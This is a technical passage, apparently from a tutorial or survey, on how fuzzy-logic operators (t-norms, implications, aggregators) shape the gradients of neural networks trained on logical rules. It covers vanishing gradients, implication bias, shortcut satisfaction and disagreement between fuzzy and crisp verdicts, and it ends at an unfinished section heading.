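Van Krieken and colleagues call an operator single-passing if, at any point, at most one of its inputs has a nonzero derivative. Minimum and maximum are the standard examples. A formula made only of single-passing operators is also single-passing, because at most one branch at each connective has a nonzero factor in the chain rule.

The minimum passes the gradient to only one input, which wastes computation because the computer has to evaluate every branch and every instance to find that input. It also makes "for all" sensitive to exceptions. If the rule is that all ravens are black and someone has painted one red, the minimum gives that raven the entire gradient, even if the network described it correctly. The advantage is that the derivative that gets through always has size 1, so it doesn't shrink or grow however many connectives it passes through.

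Daniele and van Krieken (2025), in *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search*, analyse training with Gödel logic using the numbers that go into the sigmoid in place of truth degrees, so that positive means true, negative means false and "not" flips the sign. They prove that rounding the inputs to true or false and then applying classical logic gives the same result as computing the Gödel value and rounding that. They also prove that exactly one path of nonzero derivatives connects the formula to a single atomic statement. If the formula is false, a gradient step moves that statement's value towards zero, where its truth value will eventually flip. If the formula is an "and" of several "or" clauses, the statement always belongs to a clause that is currently false. Training therefore flips one variable at a time, as does GSAT, a classical search program for logical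 puzzles, and both can get stuck.

Van Krieken and colleagues give an example with the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)", starting from a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. The Gödel value is 0.4, which comes from a, so training raises a. Once a passes 0.5, "not a" becomes the limiting value and training lowers a again. The value of a keeps oscillating around 0.5, while b and c, either of which could resolve the conflict, have derivative 0. In their test with random starting values, gradient steps reached a global optimum from 88.8% of starts. With very small steps, training gets stuck in this oscillation when b < a < ½ and c < ½, or, symmetrically, when c < 1 − a < ½ and b < ½. These cases make up one eighth of all starts, so the predicted success rate is 87.5%, close to the observed rate.

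Daniele and van Krieken's remedy, the Gödel Trick, adds random noise to each parameter so that a different input is sometimes the smallest and receives the gradient. They connect it to the Gumbel-max trick, a standard method for sampling from a set of options. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) also reports that Gödel training stalls in shallow local minima, and uses the same noise.

### Vanishing gradients

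The Łukasiewicz conjunction fails in another way because its gradient vanishes, meaning that it is zero over a whole region of inputs. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) also describes Gödel logic's gradients as vanishing, since each partial derivative of the minimum is zero on half of the input square. But the two partial derivatives are never both zero, so a gradient step on the Gödel conjunction always changes at least one input.

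Van Krieken and colleagues tested the Łukasiewicz operators on "(a and b) or (c and not a)" and reached a global optimum from about 83.5% of random starts. The other starts fail because the gradient there is zero. Both halves of the formula have truth degree 0 whenever a + b < 1 and c < a, which holds for exactly one sixth of all starts. Gradient steps from the other five sixths, or 83.3%, lead to full truth.

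The 88.8% and the 83.5% concern different formulas, so they do not rank the two logics. On the second formula, van Krieken and colleagues report that Gödel training always succeeds. On the first, Łukasiewicz training always reaches truth degree 1, because every step before that raises b or c and none lowers either. However, it may stop at a = b = c = 0.5, where the formula is fully true in Łukasiewicz logic.

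### "For all" over many inputs

Applying a t-norm repeatedly gives a "for all", and the region with a useful gradient can then shrink very fast. For truth degrees x₁, …, xₙ, the Łukasiewicz version is

max(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1), 0) = max(1 − (e₁ + … + eₙ), 0)

where eᵢ = 1 − xᵢ is the error of instance i. The gradient is nonzero only if the errors add up to less than 1, or equivalently if the average truth degree exceeds (n − 1)/n.

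How much of the input cube is that? With two inputs the region is a triangle that covers half of the square, and with three it is a corner pyramid that fills a sixth of the cube. In general, let Vₙ(t) be the volume of the region where n errors add up to less than t, for t up to 1. If the last error is e, the others must add up to less than t − e. Hence

V₁(t) = t and Vₙ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ Vₙ₋₁(t − e) de = tⁿ/n!

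Setting t = 1 gives 1/n!. Van Krieken and colleagues get the same result from the known distribution of a sum of uniform random numbers. For n = 10 the fraction is 1 in 3,628,800, or about 0.00003%.

A network's outputs are not spread evenly over the cube, so this fraction is not the probability of a nonzero gradient in practice. The four instances of the chair rule, for example, have a total error of only 0.39, so their gradient would still be nonzero. But 1,000 instances with truth degree 0.99 have a total error of 10, so the gradient is zero even though every instance is almost true.

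The Yager version with p = 2 has a nonzero gradient only when the squared errors add up to less than 1. The inputs that meet this condition form one corner of an n-dimensional ball, with volume π^(n/2) / (2ⁿ · Γ(n/2 + 1)), where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. They make up 79% of the input space for two inputs but only 0.25% for ten. (The proposition in van Krieken and colleagues' paper has n/2 + ½ inside Γ, a misprint that disagrees with the ball formula in its proof.)

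"There exists" has a similar problem. Its Łukasiewicz version, min(x₁ + … + xₙ, 1), has a nonzero gradient only where the truth degrees add up to less than 1, which is again a fraction 1/n! of the cube. Van Krieken and colleagues note that vanishing gradients are less serious here, because one true instance is enough to make the formula true. Still, more than ten instances with a truth degree of 0.1 each would stop training.

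The same problem arises in temporal logic, where n is the length of the sequence. *Time to Reason* (2026) trains networks on rules about sequences, in which "always" applies the t-norm across all time steps and "eventually" applies the t-conorm. It uses the 1/n! result to explain why Łukasiewicz logic gave less informative gradients than product logic in its experiments.

The product has no region of zero gradient, but its gradient can become too small to use when there are many inputs. The derivative for one input is the product of all the others, which is about 0.002 for ten inputs of 0.5 and about 10⁻³⁰ for a hundred. *Backward through Time, Algebraically* (2026) makes this point about long sequences and also gives a reason not to expect much from other t-norms. By a classification theorem, every continuous t-norm is built from pieces that saturate (as in Łukasiewicz logic), decay (as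 in product logic), or select one input (as in Gödel logic), so a new one can only combine these behaviors.

### Removing the clipping

One solution is to give up on t-norms for "for all". The zero gradients of the Yager family come from the outer "max(…, 0)", which keeps the result from becoming negative. Van Krieken and colleagues remove it:

1 − (e₁ᵖ + … + eₙᵖ)^(1/p)

The result is still largest when every instance is fully true, and now has a gradient when it is far from true as well. But if every instance is fully false, its value is 1 − n^(1/p), which is −1 for four instances and p = 2. To bring the range back to [0, 1], we multiply by w and subtract h, choosing the two constants so that "all false" gives 0 and "all true" gives 1. The solution is w = n^(−1/p) and h = w − 1, which yields

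1 − ((e₁ᵖ + … + eₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

This is the generalised mean error, the "for all" of Logic Tensor Networks. Its derivative for instance i is

n^(−1/p) · eᵢ^(p−1) · (e₁ᵖ + … + eₙᵖ)^(1/p − 1)

For p = 1, the unclipped Łukasiewicz case, the derivative is 1/n for every instance, whatever its truth value. For p > 1, instances with larger errors get larger derivatives. The same steps turn the Yager "there exists" into the generalised mean.

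### The logarithm of the product

The product's small gradients have the same remedy as its rounding to zero, which is to add logarithms. The logarithm is an increasing function, so maximising it also maximises the product, and we can train on

−log(x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ) = −log x₁ − log x₂ − … − log xₙ

The derivative of this loss with respect to xᵢ is −1/xᵢ, which no longer depends on the other inputs. Its magnitude grows as the truth degree xᵢ falls, from 1.1 at 0.9 to 100 at 0.01.

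If xᵢ is the network's probability for the correct label of example i, the sum −Σ log xᵢ is the cross-entropy loss. So ordinary classifier training already maximises the truth degree in product logic of "every example has its correct label".

The benefit is clearest when a sigmoid s = σ(z) produces the truth degree. With the loss 1 − s, the derivative with respect to z has size s(1 − s), or about 0.01 at s = 0.01, so training hardly corrects a confident mistake. With −log s, the derivative has size 1 − s, or 0.99, because the factor 1/s cancels the s.

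The table compares the aggregators on two examples. The first is the chair rule, where one instance has truth degree 0.615 and the other three are close to 1. The second is a rule with ten instances, each with truth degree 0.5. The entries are derivatives of the aggregated value, except in the last row, where they are derivatives of its logarithm.

| Aggregator | Chair rule: failing instance | Chair rule: each of the others | Ten instances at 0.5: each |
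|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 1 for one of them, 0 for the rest |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Product | 0.995 | 0.61 | 0.002 |
| Generalised mean error, p = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Generalised mean error, p = 2 | 0.50 | below 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Logarithm of the product | 1.63 | 1.00 | 2 |

Short rules may not need the logarithm. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) compared t-norms on a digit-addition task. The plain product was the most accurate at 91.7%, followed by Łukasiewicz at 87.5% and Gödel at 82.9%. They suggest that with short rules and plenty of labels, truth degrees rarely come close enough to 0 to cause trouble. Computing the product by adding logarithms and exponentiating the sum, which has the same derivatives in theory, gave 90.5%, so a gap of about one point is weak evidence of a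 difference between logics. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* also generally found the product best among the fuzzy options. According to that paper, vanishing gradients do less harm when the logic is only one term in the loss, because the network still learns from its direct predictions.

### Building the loss from a generator

Cross-entropy appeared above because we took the logarithm of a product. Giannini, Marra and colleagues (2019), in *On the relation between Loss Functions and T-Norms*, show that other t-norms come with losses of their own. They start from a generator, a strictly decreasing function g on [0, 1] with g(1) = 0. We can think of g(x) as the penalty for a statement with truth degree x. To combine two statements, we add their penalties and convert the sum back into a truth degree:

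T(x, y) = g⁻¹(min(g(x) + g(y), g(0)))

With g(x) = 1 − x, the inputs 0.9 and 0.2 have penalties 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum is 0.9, which converts back to 0.1, the Łukasiewicz conjunction. With g(x) = −log x, the penalties are 0.105 and 1.609, and their sum converts back to 0.18, the ordinary product. The generator g(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ gives the Yager family. The minimum has no generator, because min(x, x) = x would require 2g(x) = g(x).

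The cap g(0) is the penalty for a fully false statement, and it determines whether gradients can vanish. For −log x the cap is infinite, so it never takes effect, and the t-norm is called *strict*. For 1 − x the cap is 1, and t-norms with a finite cap like this are called *nilpotent*. Once the penalties add up to more than 1, the result stays at 0, so the gradient is zero.

Giannini and colleagues then use the same g to turn the truth degree of "for all" back into a penalty. This undoes g⁻¹ and leaves a simple loss:

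L = g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(xₙ), capped at g(0) if that is finite

Product logic gives the cross-entropy loss. Łukasiewicz logic gives the L₁ loss, which is the sum of the absolute errors, if we leave out the cap, as Giannini and colleagues do for labelled examples. With the cap, the loss would be flat on all but 1/n! of the cube, as before.

Marra, Giannini and colleagues (2019) extend this to whole knowledge bases in *T-Norms Driven Loss Functions for Machine Learning*. They object that earlier systems chose the connectives, quantifiers and loss separately. For example, some used an average for "for all", which has no direct justification in logic. In their method, the generator determines all three. For many formulas, g and g⁻¹ also cancel throughout, so the loss applies g only to the network's outputs and combines the results using addition, subtraction, minimum and maximum. The fuzzy "or"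 derived from De Morgan's law is an exception.

A family of generators with one adjustable number λ makes it possible to vary the strictness:

g(x) = (1 − x^λ)/λ, or −log x when λ = 0

When the Schweizer–Sklar generator is used as the loss, its derivative with respect to a statement's truth value x has magnitude x^(λ−1). At x = 0.1, this is 1 for λ = 1 (Łukasiewicz), 10 for λ = 0 (product) and 100 for λ = −1, so lowering λ increases the gradient for statements that are nearly false. In Giannini and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, cross-entropy (λ = 0) converged faster than the L₁ loss (λ = 1), and a wide range of other settings converged even faster.

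Stronger corrections do not always improve accuracy. Marra and colleagues classified 3,312 scientific papers by field, using the rule that a paper and the papers it cites belong to the same field. When 90% of the papers had labels, product logic reached 79.4% accuracy and Łukasiewicz logic 78.6%. When only 10% had labels, Łukasiewicz logic did better, with 70.7% against 68.6%. The strictest setting, λ = −1.5, fell to 66.0% and varied most between runs. Marra and colleagues' explanation is that labels should always hold, but papers sometimes cite work from other fields, so a loss that penalises each exception heavily gives the citation rule too much weight.

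## Why are if-then rules hard to train on?

The chair rule and the citation rule both have the form "if A, then C", as does much written background knowledge. A is the antecedent and C the consequent, and we write a and c for their truth degrees. A statement built with "and" or "or" becomes truer only when one of its parts does, but an "if … then" rule also becomes truer when its antecedent becomes *less* true. Training can therefore repair a violated rule in two very different ways, by raising c or by lowering a.

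### Two ways to build "if … then"

So far we have read "if A, then C" as "not A, or C". With a t-conorm S as the "or", this gives an *S-implication*:

I(a, c) = S(1 − a, c)

This reading is still in use. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026), for instance, applies it to rules about sequences of events.

Mathematical fuzzy logic usually starts from the t-norm T instead. Someone who accepts A to degree a and the rule to degree b can conclude C to degree T(a, b). The rule's truth degree is the largest b for which this conclusion does not exceed c:

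I(a, c) = the largest b with T(a, b) ≤ c

The result is the residual of T, or *R-implication*. For the product, the largest b with ab ≤ c is c/a, capped at 1. For the minimum, every b works if a ≤ c, so the rule's value is 1; otherwise it is c. For the Łukasiewicz t-norm, it is 1 − a + c, capped at 1, which is also the Łukasiewicz S-implication.

| Implication | Kind | Truth degree | Derivative for c | Derivative for a |
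|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | S (Gödel) | max(1 − a, c) | 1 if a + c > 1, else 0 | −1 if a + c < 1, else 0 |
| Reichenbach | S (product) | 1 − a + ac | a | −(1 − c) |
| Łukasiewicz | S and R | min(1 − a + c, 1) | 1 if a > c, else 0 | −1 if a > c, else 0 |
| Gödel | R (minimum) | 1 if a ≤ c, else c | 1 if a > c, else 0 | 0 |
| Goguen | R (product) | 1 if a ≤ c, else c/a | 1/a if a > c, else 0 | −c/a² if a > c, else 0 |

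Some implications of each kind break a law of classical logic. When A has degree 0.5, "if A, then A" gets only 0.75 from Reichenbach and 0.5 from Kleene-Dienes, while every R-implication gives it 1. Gödel and Goguen, however, can give a rule and its contrapositive different values. If "raven" has degree 0.9 and "black" 0.2, Goguen gives "if raven, then black" about 0.22 and "if not black, then not raven" 0.125. The S-implications always give the two the same value. Of the five implications, only Łukasiewicz satisfies both laws.

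When a is exactly 0 or 1, all five implications agree. They give 1 for a false antecedent and c for a true one. The choice of implication therefore doesn't matter when the antecedent is a yes-or-no fact about the data. This is the case for the robustness property, because the network has no influence over whether x lies within ε of x₀. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) had to allow for this when they compared implications in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*. They took an existing rule of the form "if the top class is 'car', then 'truck' scores at least as high as 'dog'" and replaced its antecedent with the softer condition that "car" scores at least 0.1. The difficulties below arise when the antecedent's truth value depends on the network's confidence, which training can change.

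### What to do about a white raven

When a network's outputs conflict with an if-then rule, the rule alone doesn't determine which output is wrong, or whether either is. For example, a network might assign an object a confidence of 0.9 for "raven" and 0.2 for "black", which conflicts with the rule "all ravens are black". Van Krieken and colleagues distinguish four explanations. The object may be a black raven, in which case training should raise "black". It may be neither a raven nor black, in which case training should lower "raven". Both outputs may be wrong. Or both may be right, because white ravens exist and are exceptions to the rule.

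Each implication still determines how training adjusts the two confidences. The table shows where they end up if very small gradient steps change them directly and stop when the rule is fully true. Each pair lists the confidence in "raven", then in "black".

| Implication | Starting from (0.9, 0.2) | Starting from (0.6, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | (0.9, 1) | (0, 0.2) |
| Reichenbach | (0.41, 1) | (0, 0.47) |
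| Łukasiewicz | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.4, 0.4) |
| Gödel | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| Goguen | (0.65, 0.65) | (0.45, 0.45) |

The Reichenbach row follows from the implication's derivatives. As a falls at rate 1 − c and c rises at rate a, the quantity a² − (1 − c)² stays constant. It starts at 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17, so a is √0.17, or about 0.41, when c reaches 1. The network's confidence in "raven" therefore falls from 0.9 to about 0.41, although raising its confidence in "black" alone could have satisfied the rule. Van Krieken and colleagues describe the same effect for a start at (0.6, 0.5), which ends near (0.3, 1).

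For a rule such as "if it is a raven, then it is black", training with the Kleene-Dienes implication changes the network's confidence in either the antecedent ("raven") or the consequent ("black"), but not both. A small difference in their starting values can decide which one changes. The Gödel implication never lowers confidence in the antecedent, so it can't correct a network that has mistaken a swan for a raven.

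The dissertation *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (van Krieken, 2024) has a parable about this difficulty on its cover. A learner sees a white raven, and its teachers, who know that ravens are black, tell it that the bird is not a raven. Many training steps later, the learner reports only black ravens, the loss has halved, and the teachers are satisfied.

### Why the non-ravens dominate

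Most things in the world are neither ravens nor black. So if the network reports a non-black raven and we know nothing else about the object, the object is most likely not a raven. Lowering the truth value of the antecedent ("this is a raven") is usually the right correction, but it teaches the network little about what ravens look like.

Training with the Reichenbach implication also lowers the antecedent when the rule is already satisfied. At a = 0 and c = 0 the rule is fully true, yet the derivative for a is −1, its largest possible size. Suppose we average the truth degrees over a batch containing one raven, with confidences of 0.9 for "raven" and 0.2 for "black", and 99 other objects, with confidences of 0.1 for both. Before the division by 100, the raven contributes derivatives of size 0.9 for "black" and 0.8 for "raven", a total of 1.7. Each other object contributes 0.1 and 0.9, a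 total of 1. The one real violation then accounts for 1.7% of the gradient, while 89% of the gradient lowers "raven". These corrections all act on the same network parameters, so the network can learn to classify nothing as a raven.

He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, call this tendency implication bias and show it on a toy problem. Their objects fall into four clusters, each with its own colour and shape, such as blue circles and green squares. They gave a small network labels for the shapes and a single Reichenbach rule, either "if blue, then circle" or "if circle, then blue". Before training on the rule, the network predicted the colours correctly. With "if blue, then circle", it stopped predicting blue. With "if circle, then blue", it even misclassified shapes, for which it had labels. Three of the four clusters were unrelated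 to either rule, but their small losses added up to a large gradient.

Van Krieken and colleagues connect the imbalance to the raven paradox, which the philosopher Carl Hempel described in 1945. An instance of a general statement seems to be evidence for that statement and for any equivalent one. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A green apple is an instance of the second statement, so it should be evidence that all ravens are black. Fuzzy logics reproduce the paradox because the rule is fully true for both a black raven and a green apple. A network that predicts a thousand black ravens and one white raven gets the same truth degree as one that predicts a thousand apples and one white raven, although the first seems much closer to having learned the rule.

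*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out that background knowledge can make some classes harder to learn than others, even when all classes are equally common in the data.

Removing the derivative for the antecedent did not solve the problem in van Krieken and colleagues' digit experiments. The Gödel implication lacks this derivative but otherwise has the same derivatives as the Łukasiewicz implication. It had the lowest accuracy of any implication in these experiments, below that of a network trained without rules. They suggest that corrections to the antecedent are usually right, even if repetitive, while corrections to the consequent are often wrong.

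### Two test points

Two points from van Krieken and colleagues' analysis show the differences. At a = 0.1 and c = 0, the network gives low values to both "raven" and "black". At a = 0.499 and c = 0.5, it gives both a value near the middle of the range. Each pair in the table lists the derivative with respect to c first, then a.

| Implication | Truth degree at (0.1, 0) | Derivatives | Truth degree at (0.499, 0.5) | Derivatives |
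|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | 0.9 | (0, −1) | 0.501 | (0, −1) |
| Reichenbach | 0.9 | (0.1, −1) | 0.75 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.9 | (1, −1) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| Gödel | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| Goguen | 0 | (10, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) |

At the first point, the sensible response is to do nothing or to lower "raven" slightly. Under Gödel and Goguen, however, the rule is completely false, and training raises "black". Goguen's derivative for "black" is 10 here and would be 100 at a = 0.01, so the push toward "black" grows stronger as the object looks less like a raven.

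At the second point, the three R-implications give no gradient. An R-implication returns the largest b for which T(a, b) ≤ c. If a ≤ c, that b is 1, because T(a, 1) = a. The truth degree is therefore 1 across half of all possible inputs, and its derivatives there are 0. Van Krieken and colleagues say that this can be acceptable in some applications, but a network that can't tell whether an object is a raven still has more to learn. The flat region does remove some of the imbalance, because the 99 objects at (0.1, 0.1) would contribute nothing. But if the network's confidence in "black" were slightly lower than in "raven" for these objects, the Goguen implication's gradient would raise it for every one of them.

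A tiny change in one input can sharply change an implication's gradient or truth degree. Suppose "black" is 0.5 in the rule "if raven, then black". If "raven" rises from 0.499 to 0.501, training with the Kleene-Dienes implication switches from lowering "raven" to raising "black", and the Gödel truth degree drops from 1 to 0.5.

The experiments by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan mostly fit this analysis. They used rules about similar classes and part of a data set of clothing photographs, some of them wrongly labelled. When trained without the rules, the network classified 77.6% of images correctly and satisfied the rules on 84.3%. The Reichenbach implication raised satisfaction to 92.6% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Gödel, Goguen and Łukasiewicz raised satisfaction to 91–97%, but accuracy fell to 63–67%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same three lowered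 accuracy by only one to four points. Flinkow and colleagues chose the weight of the logical loss separately for each implication from 15 candidates, and warn that a badly chosen weight can make the Gödel implication look better than the best alternatives. The derivatives and these results therefore both count against Rinaldi and Serafini's choice of Goguen as the default in sLTN, though neither rules out good performance with careful tuning.

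### Sigmoidal implications

Van Krieken and colleagues' own proposal keeps the Reichenbach implication but reduces its gradient where the rule is nearly true. They pass the truth degree I through an S-shaped curve and rescale the result so that 0 stays 0 and 1 stays 1:

σ_I = ((1 + e^(s/2)) · σ(s · (I − ½)) − 1) / (e^(s/2) − 1)

Here σ is the sigmoid, and s sets the steepness. The paper defines σ with eᶻ instead of e⁻ᶻ, a mistake that would turn true rules into false ones. A more general version has a second parameter that moves the steep part of the curve. When s is close to 0, the curve is almost a straight line and the function is close to the Reichenbach implication.

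The chain rule multiplies both Reichenbach derivatives by the slope of the curve. With s = 9, the value used in the paper, the slope is about 2.3 at I = ½ and 0.1 at I = 0 and I = 1. At the test point (0.1, 0), the derivatives shrink from (0.1, −1) to (0.02, −0.24). At (0.499, 0.5) they are still about (0.39, −0.40), so a network whose outputs are near ½ keeps learning.

The aggregator also affects the balance, since the logarithm of the product and the generalised mean error with p = 2 both give more weight to instances that are further from true. The raven's share of the total gradient in the batch of 100 objects is as follows.

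| Implication | Aggregator | Raven's share |
|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | Average | 1.7% |
| Reichenbach | Logarithm of the product | 5.3% |
| Reichenbach | Generalised mean error, p = 2 | 12% |
| Sigmoidal, s = 9 | Average | 7.2% |
| Sigmoidal, s = 9 | Logarithm of the product | 40% |

The curve multiplies both derivatives by the same number, so it can't change the balance between raising "black" and lowering "raven". The raven that starts at (0.9, 0.2) still ends at (0.41, 1). The curve's slope is also always positive, so, as He and colleagues note, a sigmoidal implication built from a biased implication is biased too.

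He and colleagues change the weighting of the examples instead. One version of their method ignores every example whose loss on a rule is below a threshold, and another squares each loss before averaging, much as the generalised mean error does. They tested it on photographs arranged as sums, with each of ten object classes standing for a digit and 100 rules such as "if the first two pictures show 5 and 2, the next two show 0 and 7". With eight labelled photographs per class, the Reichenbach loss reached 19% accuracy and the threshold version 85%. On a task with weaker rules, such as "if shark, then fish", the threshold version reached 45.6%, only slightly more than the 45.2% of a network without any rules. The threshold must also be set carefully, because an example can have a low loss either because the rule doesn't apply or because the network has already learned it.

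They also tried replacing "if … then" with "if and only if", so that a rule could no longer be satisfied just by denying its antecedent. This made matters worse when the list of rules was incomplete, because the new statements were then often false. For example, "if something is a raven, then it is black" is true, but "something is a raven if and only if it is black" is false because many black things are not ravens.

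### Satisfying a rule by making its antecedent false

Even with perfectly balanced examples, a network can satisfy a rule in a way the rule's author did not intend. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with handwritten digits in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed the labels of all the sixes from the training data and instead supplied the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, then the image is a 6. The network could in principle learn to recognise sixes from this rule alone.

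None of the five existing translations they tested achieved this. One of the five, DL2, is a differentiable logic but not a fuzzy one. It assigns each statement a penalty and computes "or" by multiplying the penalties. The table gives results for three of the methods. All columns except accuracy refer to images of sixes.

| Method | Accuracy on all digits | Rule satisfied | Antecedent false | Consequent true |
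|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 0% |
| DL2 | 89.3% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | 98.8% | 98.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

DL2 made the rule true for most sixes by training the network not to classify an upside-down 6 as a 9. The network never recognised a six, yet DL2 looks successful if judged by rule satisfaction alone. Li and colleagues call this *shortcut satisfaction*. The shortcut also reduced accuracy on digits from a different collection, from 75.4% for the network trained without the rule to 69.9% for the one trained with DL2.

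This result occurs partly because the loss multiplies two penalties, S₁ for violating "the antecedent is false" and S₂ for violating "the consequent is true". The derivative of S₁ · S₂ with respect to S₂ is S₁. As training makes the antecedent false, S₁ approaches 0, and so does the gradient that trains the network to make the consequent true.

Li and colleagues replace the product with a weighted sum,

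τ · S₁ + (1 − τ) · S₂, with τ between 0 and 1

and train τ along with the network. The two weights start out equal, so both halves of the "or" receive a gradient from the beginning, and τ then shifts towards the half with the smaller penalty. For "and", the weights shift towards the larger penalty instead. Once the weights have converged, "or" is the minimum of the penalties and "and" the maximum, as in Gödel logic, but on the way there training is not single-passing.

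They also do away with the hand-tuned weight of the logical loss. They treat the rule's penalty μ as a random quantity that should be 0 and add a term close to

log δ + μ²/(2δ²)

to the ordinary loss, where δ measures the typical size of the penalty. They reset δ² to the average penalty as training proceeds, so the term puts more weight on the remaining violations as they become smaller. An epoch of training took at most 8% longer than without rules.

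The method also did better than DL2 on three other tasks. In one, a network had to read handwritten formulas, given the rule that two operators never appear side by side. With 2% of the data labeled, the method satisfied the rule on 82.4% of formulas, compared with 57.5% for DL2, and computed 65.1% of the results correctly, compared with 62.9%.

Li and colleagues' theory gives weaker support for their method than these experiments do. They prove that, after the weights converge, a loss of zero is equivalent to satisfying the formula, and that a stronger formula never has a lower loss than a weaker one. Neither result excludes the shortcut, because a false antecedent also gives a loss of zero, and the weighted sum treats the two halves of the "or" alike. If making the antecedent false is the easier way to reduce the loss, τ will shift towards that half. In the digit task, the labelled nines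 probably made this harder, since the network still had to recognise them. Li and colleagues did not compare their method with sigmoidal implications or He and colleagues' weighting, so it is unclear how much of the improvement simpler remedies could achieve.

A formal verifier would also miss the shortcut, because a rule with a false antecedent is true in crisp logic too. Engineers who verify hardware and software call this problem *antecedent failure*. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) credits Beatty and Bryant with first defining it formally in 1994. To test for it, engineers replace the consequent with "false" and check the rule again. If the altered rule still holds, its antecedent is never true. For the network trained with DL2, the altered rule would hold on 91.3% of the sixes, as often as the original.

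## Can fuzzy logics disagree about whether a network satisfies a property?

A network that exploits a false antecedent still satisfies its rule in crisp logic, but a fuzzy logic can give the wrong verdict on whether a network satisfies a rule. To turn a formula's truth degree into a verdict, we need a cut-off, and the natural choice is 0.5. The property counts as satisfied above the cut-off and violated below it. We can instead apply the cut-off to each *atom*, a statement without connectives such as "o₂ is a cushion", and then evaluate the formula in classical logic, which gives the crisp verdict. The two methods can give different verdicts for the same network outputs.

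| Formula | Each atom | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz | Crisp verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" of ten atoms | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0 | satisfied |
| "Or" of three atoms | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.784 | 1 | violated |
| A or not A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | satisfied, whether A is true or false |

In the first row, every atom counts as true, so the conjunction does too. But multiplying the ten truth degrees of 0.9 gives 0.35, and subtracting ten errors of 0.1 from 1, as Łukasiewicz logic does, gives 0. In the second row, every atom counts as false, yet Łukasiewicz logic makes the disjunction fully true.

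The logics can also disagree about which of two networks is better. Suppose a property requires ten labels to be present. One network has confidence 0.9 in each of them. Another has confidence 1 in nine and 0.45 in the tenth, so it breaks the property. Gödel logic gives the two networks truth values of 0.9 and 0.45, product logic gives 0.35 and 0.45, and Łukasiewicz logic gives 0 and 0.45. In product and Łukasiewicz logic, the network that breaks the property therefore has the lower logical loss.

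With p = 2, the generalised mean error of Logic Tensor Networks gives the two networks scores of 0.90 and 0.83. This ranks them correctly, but both pass because their scores are above 0.5. The score exceeds 0.5 whenever the mean squared error is below 0.25, so a network can pass with almost a quarter of the instances completely false if the rest are completely true. For other exponents, the share of false instances must be below 2⁻ᵖ, which is 1/2 for p = 1 and 1/64 for p = 6.

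### Why minimum and maximum preserve the verdict

Suppose a formula contains only "and", "or" and "not", computed as min(x, y), max(x, y) and 1 − x, and no atom has truth degree exactly 0.5. Then cutting the formula's truth degree at 0.5 always gives the crisp verdict. The proof checks one connective at a time:

- 1 − x is above 0.5 exactly when x is below 0.5.
- min(x, y) is above 0.5 exactly when both x and y are.
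- max(x, y) is above 0.5 exactly when at least one of them is.

These are the classical truth tables for "not", "and" and "or". No operation can create a tie, because each returns either one of its inputs or 1 minus its input. So if the verdicts on the parts are correct, the verdict on the whole is too, and we can repeat this step from the atoms up to the full formula. Daniele and van Krieken prove their rounding result for Gödel logic in the same way.

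The result also covers "for all" and "there exists" over a finite list, if we compute them as a minimum and a maximum. It covers the Kleene-Dienes implication, max(1 − a, c), but not the Gödel implication. For a = 0.4 and c = 0.3, the Gödel implication gives 0.3, which counts as false, although the rule should be true because its antecedent is false.

If the formula contains negation, the cut-off has to be 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.6, an atom with truth degree 0.55 would count as false, and so would its negation at 0.45. The form of the negation matters too. Affeldt and colleagues, in their 2026 comparison of logics, give Gödel and product logic their customary negation, which maps every truth degree above 0 to 0. With a cut-off of 0.5, an atom at 0.2 and its negation then both count as false. Counting everything above 0 as true would restore agreement, but a sigmoid's output is always above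 0, so every atom would count as true.

### False alarms and false assurance

Product and Łukasiewicz logic make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a truth degree below 0.5 for a network that satisfies the property, and a false assurance is a truth degree above 0.5 for a network that violates it.

No t-norm exceeds the smaller of its inputs, so an "and" of atoms can score above 0.5 only if every atom does. Its only possible error is a false alarm. By De Morgan's law, a t-conorm is never below the larger of its inputs, so the only possible error for an "or" of atoms is false assurance. Both errors become more likely as the formula grows. If all atoms have the same truth degree, that degree must exceed the following values for the formula to pass.

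| Number of atoms | "And", product | "And", Łukasiewicz | "Or", product | "Or", Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.75 | 0.293 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.95 | 0.067 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

In Gödel logic every entry would be 0.5.

A false alarm in training mostly wastes effort, because the network keeps training on a property it already satisfies. False assurance is more serious for anyone who reads the truth degree as a test result. If-then rules are prone to it because they are evaluated as the disjunction "not A, or C". In the chair example, lowering the network's confidence in "cushion" from 0.5 to 0.45 means that it classifies the object as a chair and a part of it as neither a cushion nor an armrest, which breaks the rule. The truth degree is 0.45 in Gödel logic, 0.58 in product logic and 0.70 in Łukasiewicz logic, so only Gödel logic detects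 the violation.

### A truth degree of exactly 1

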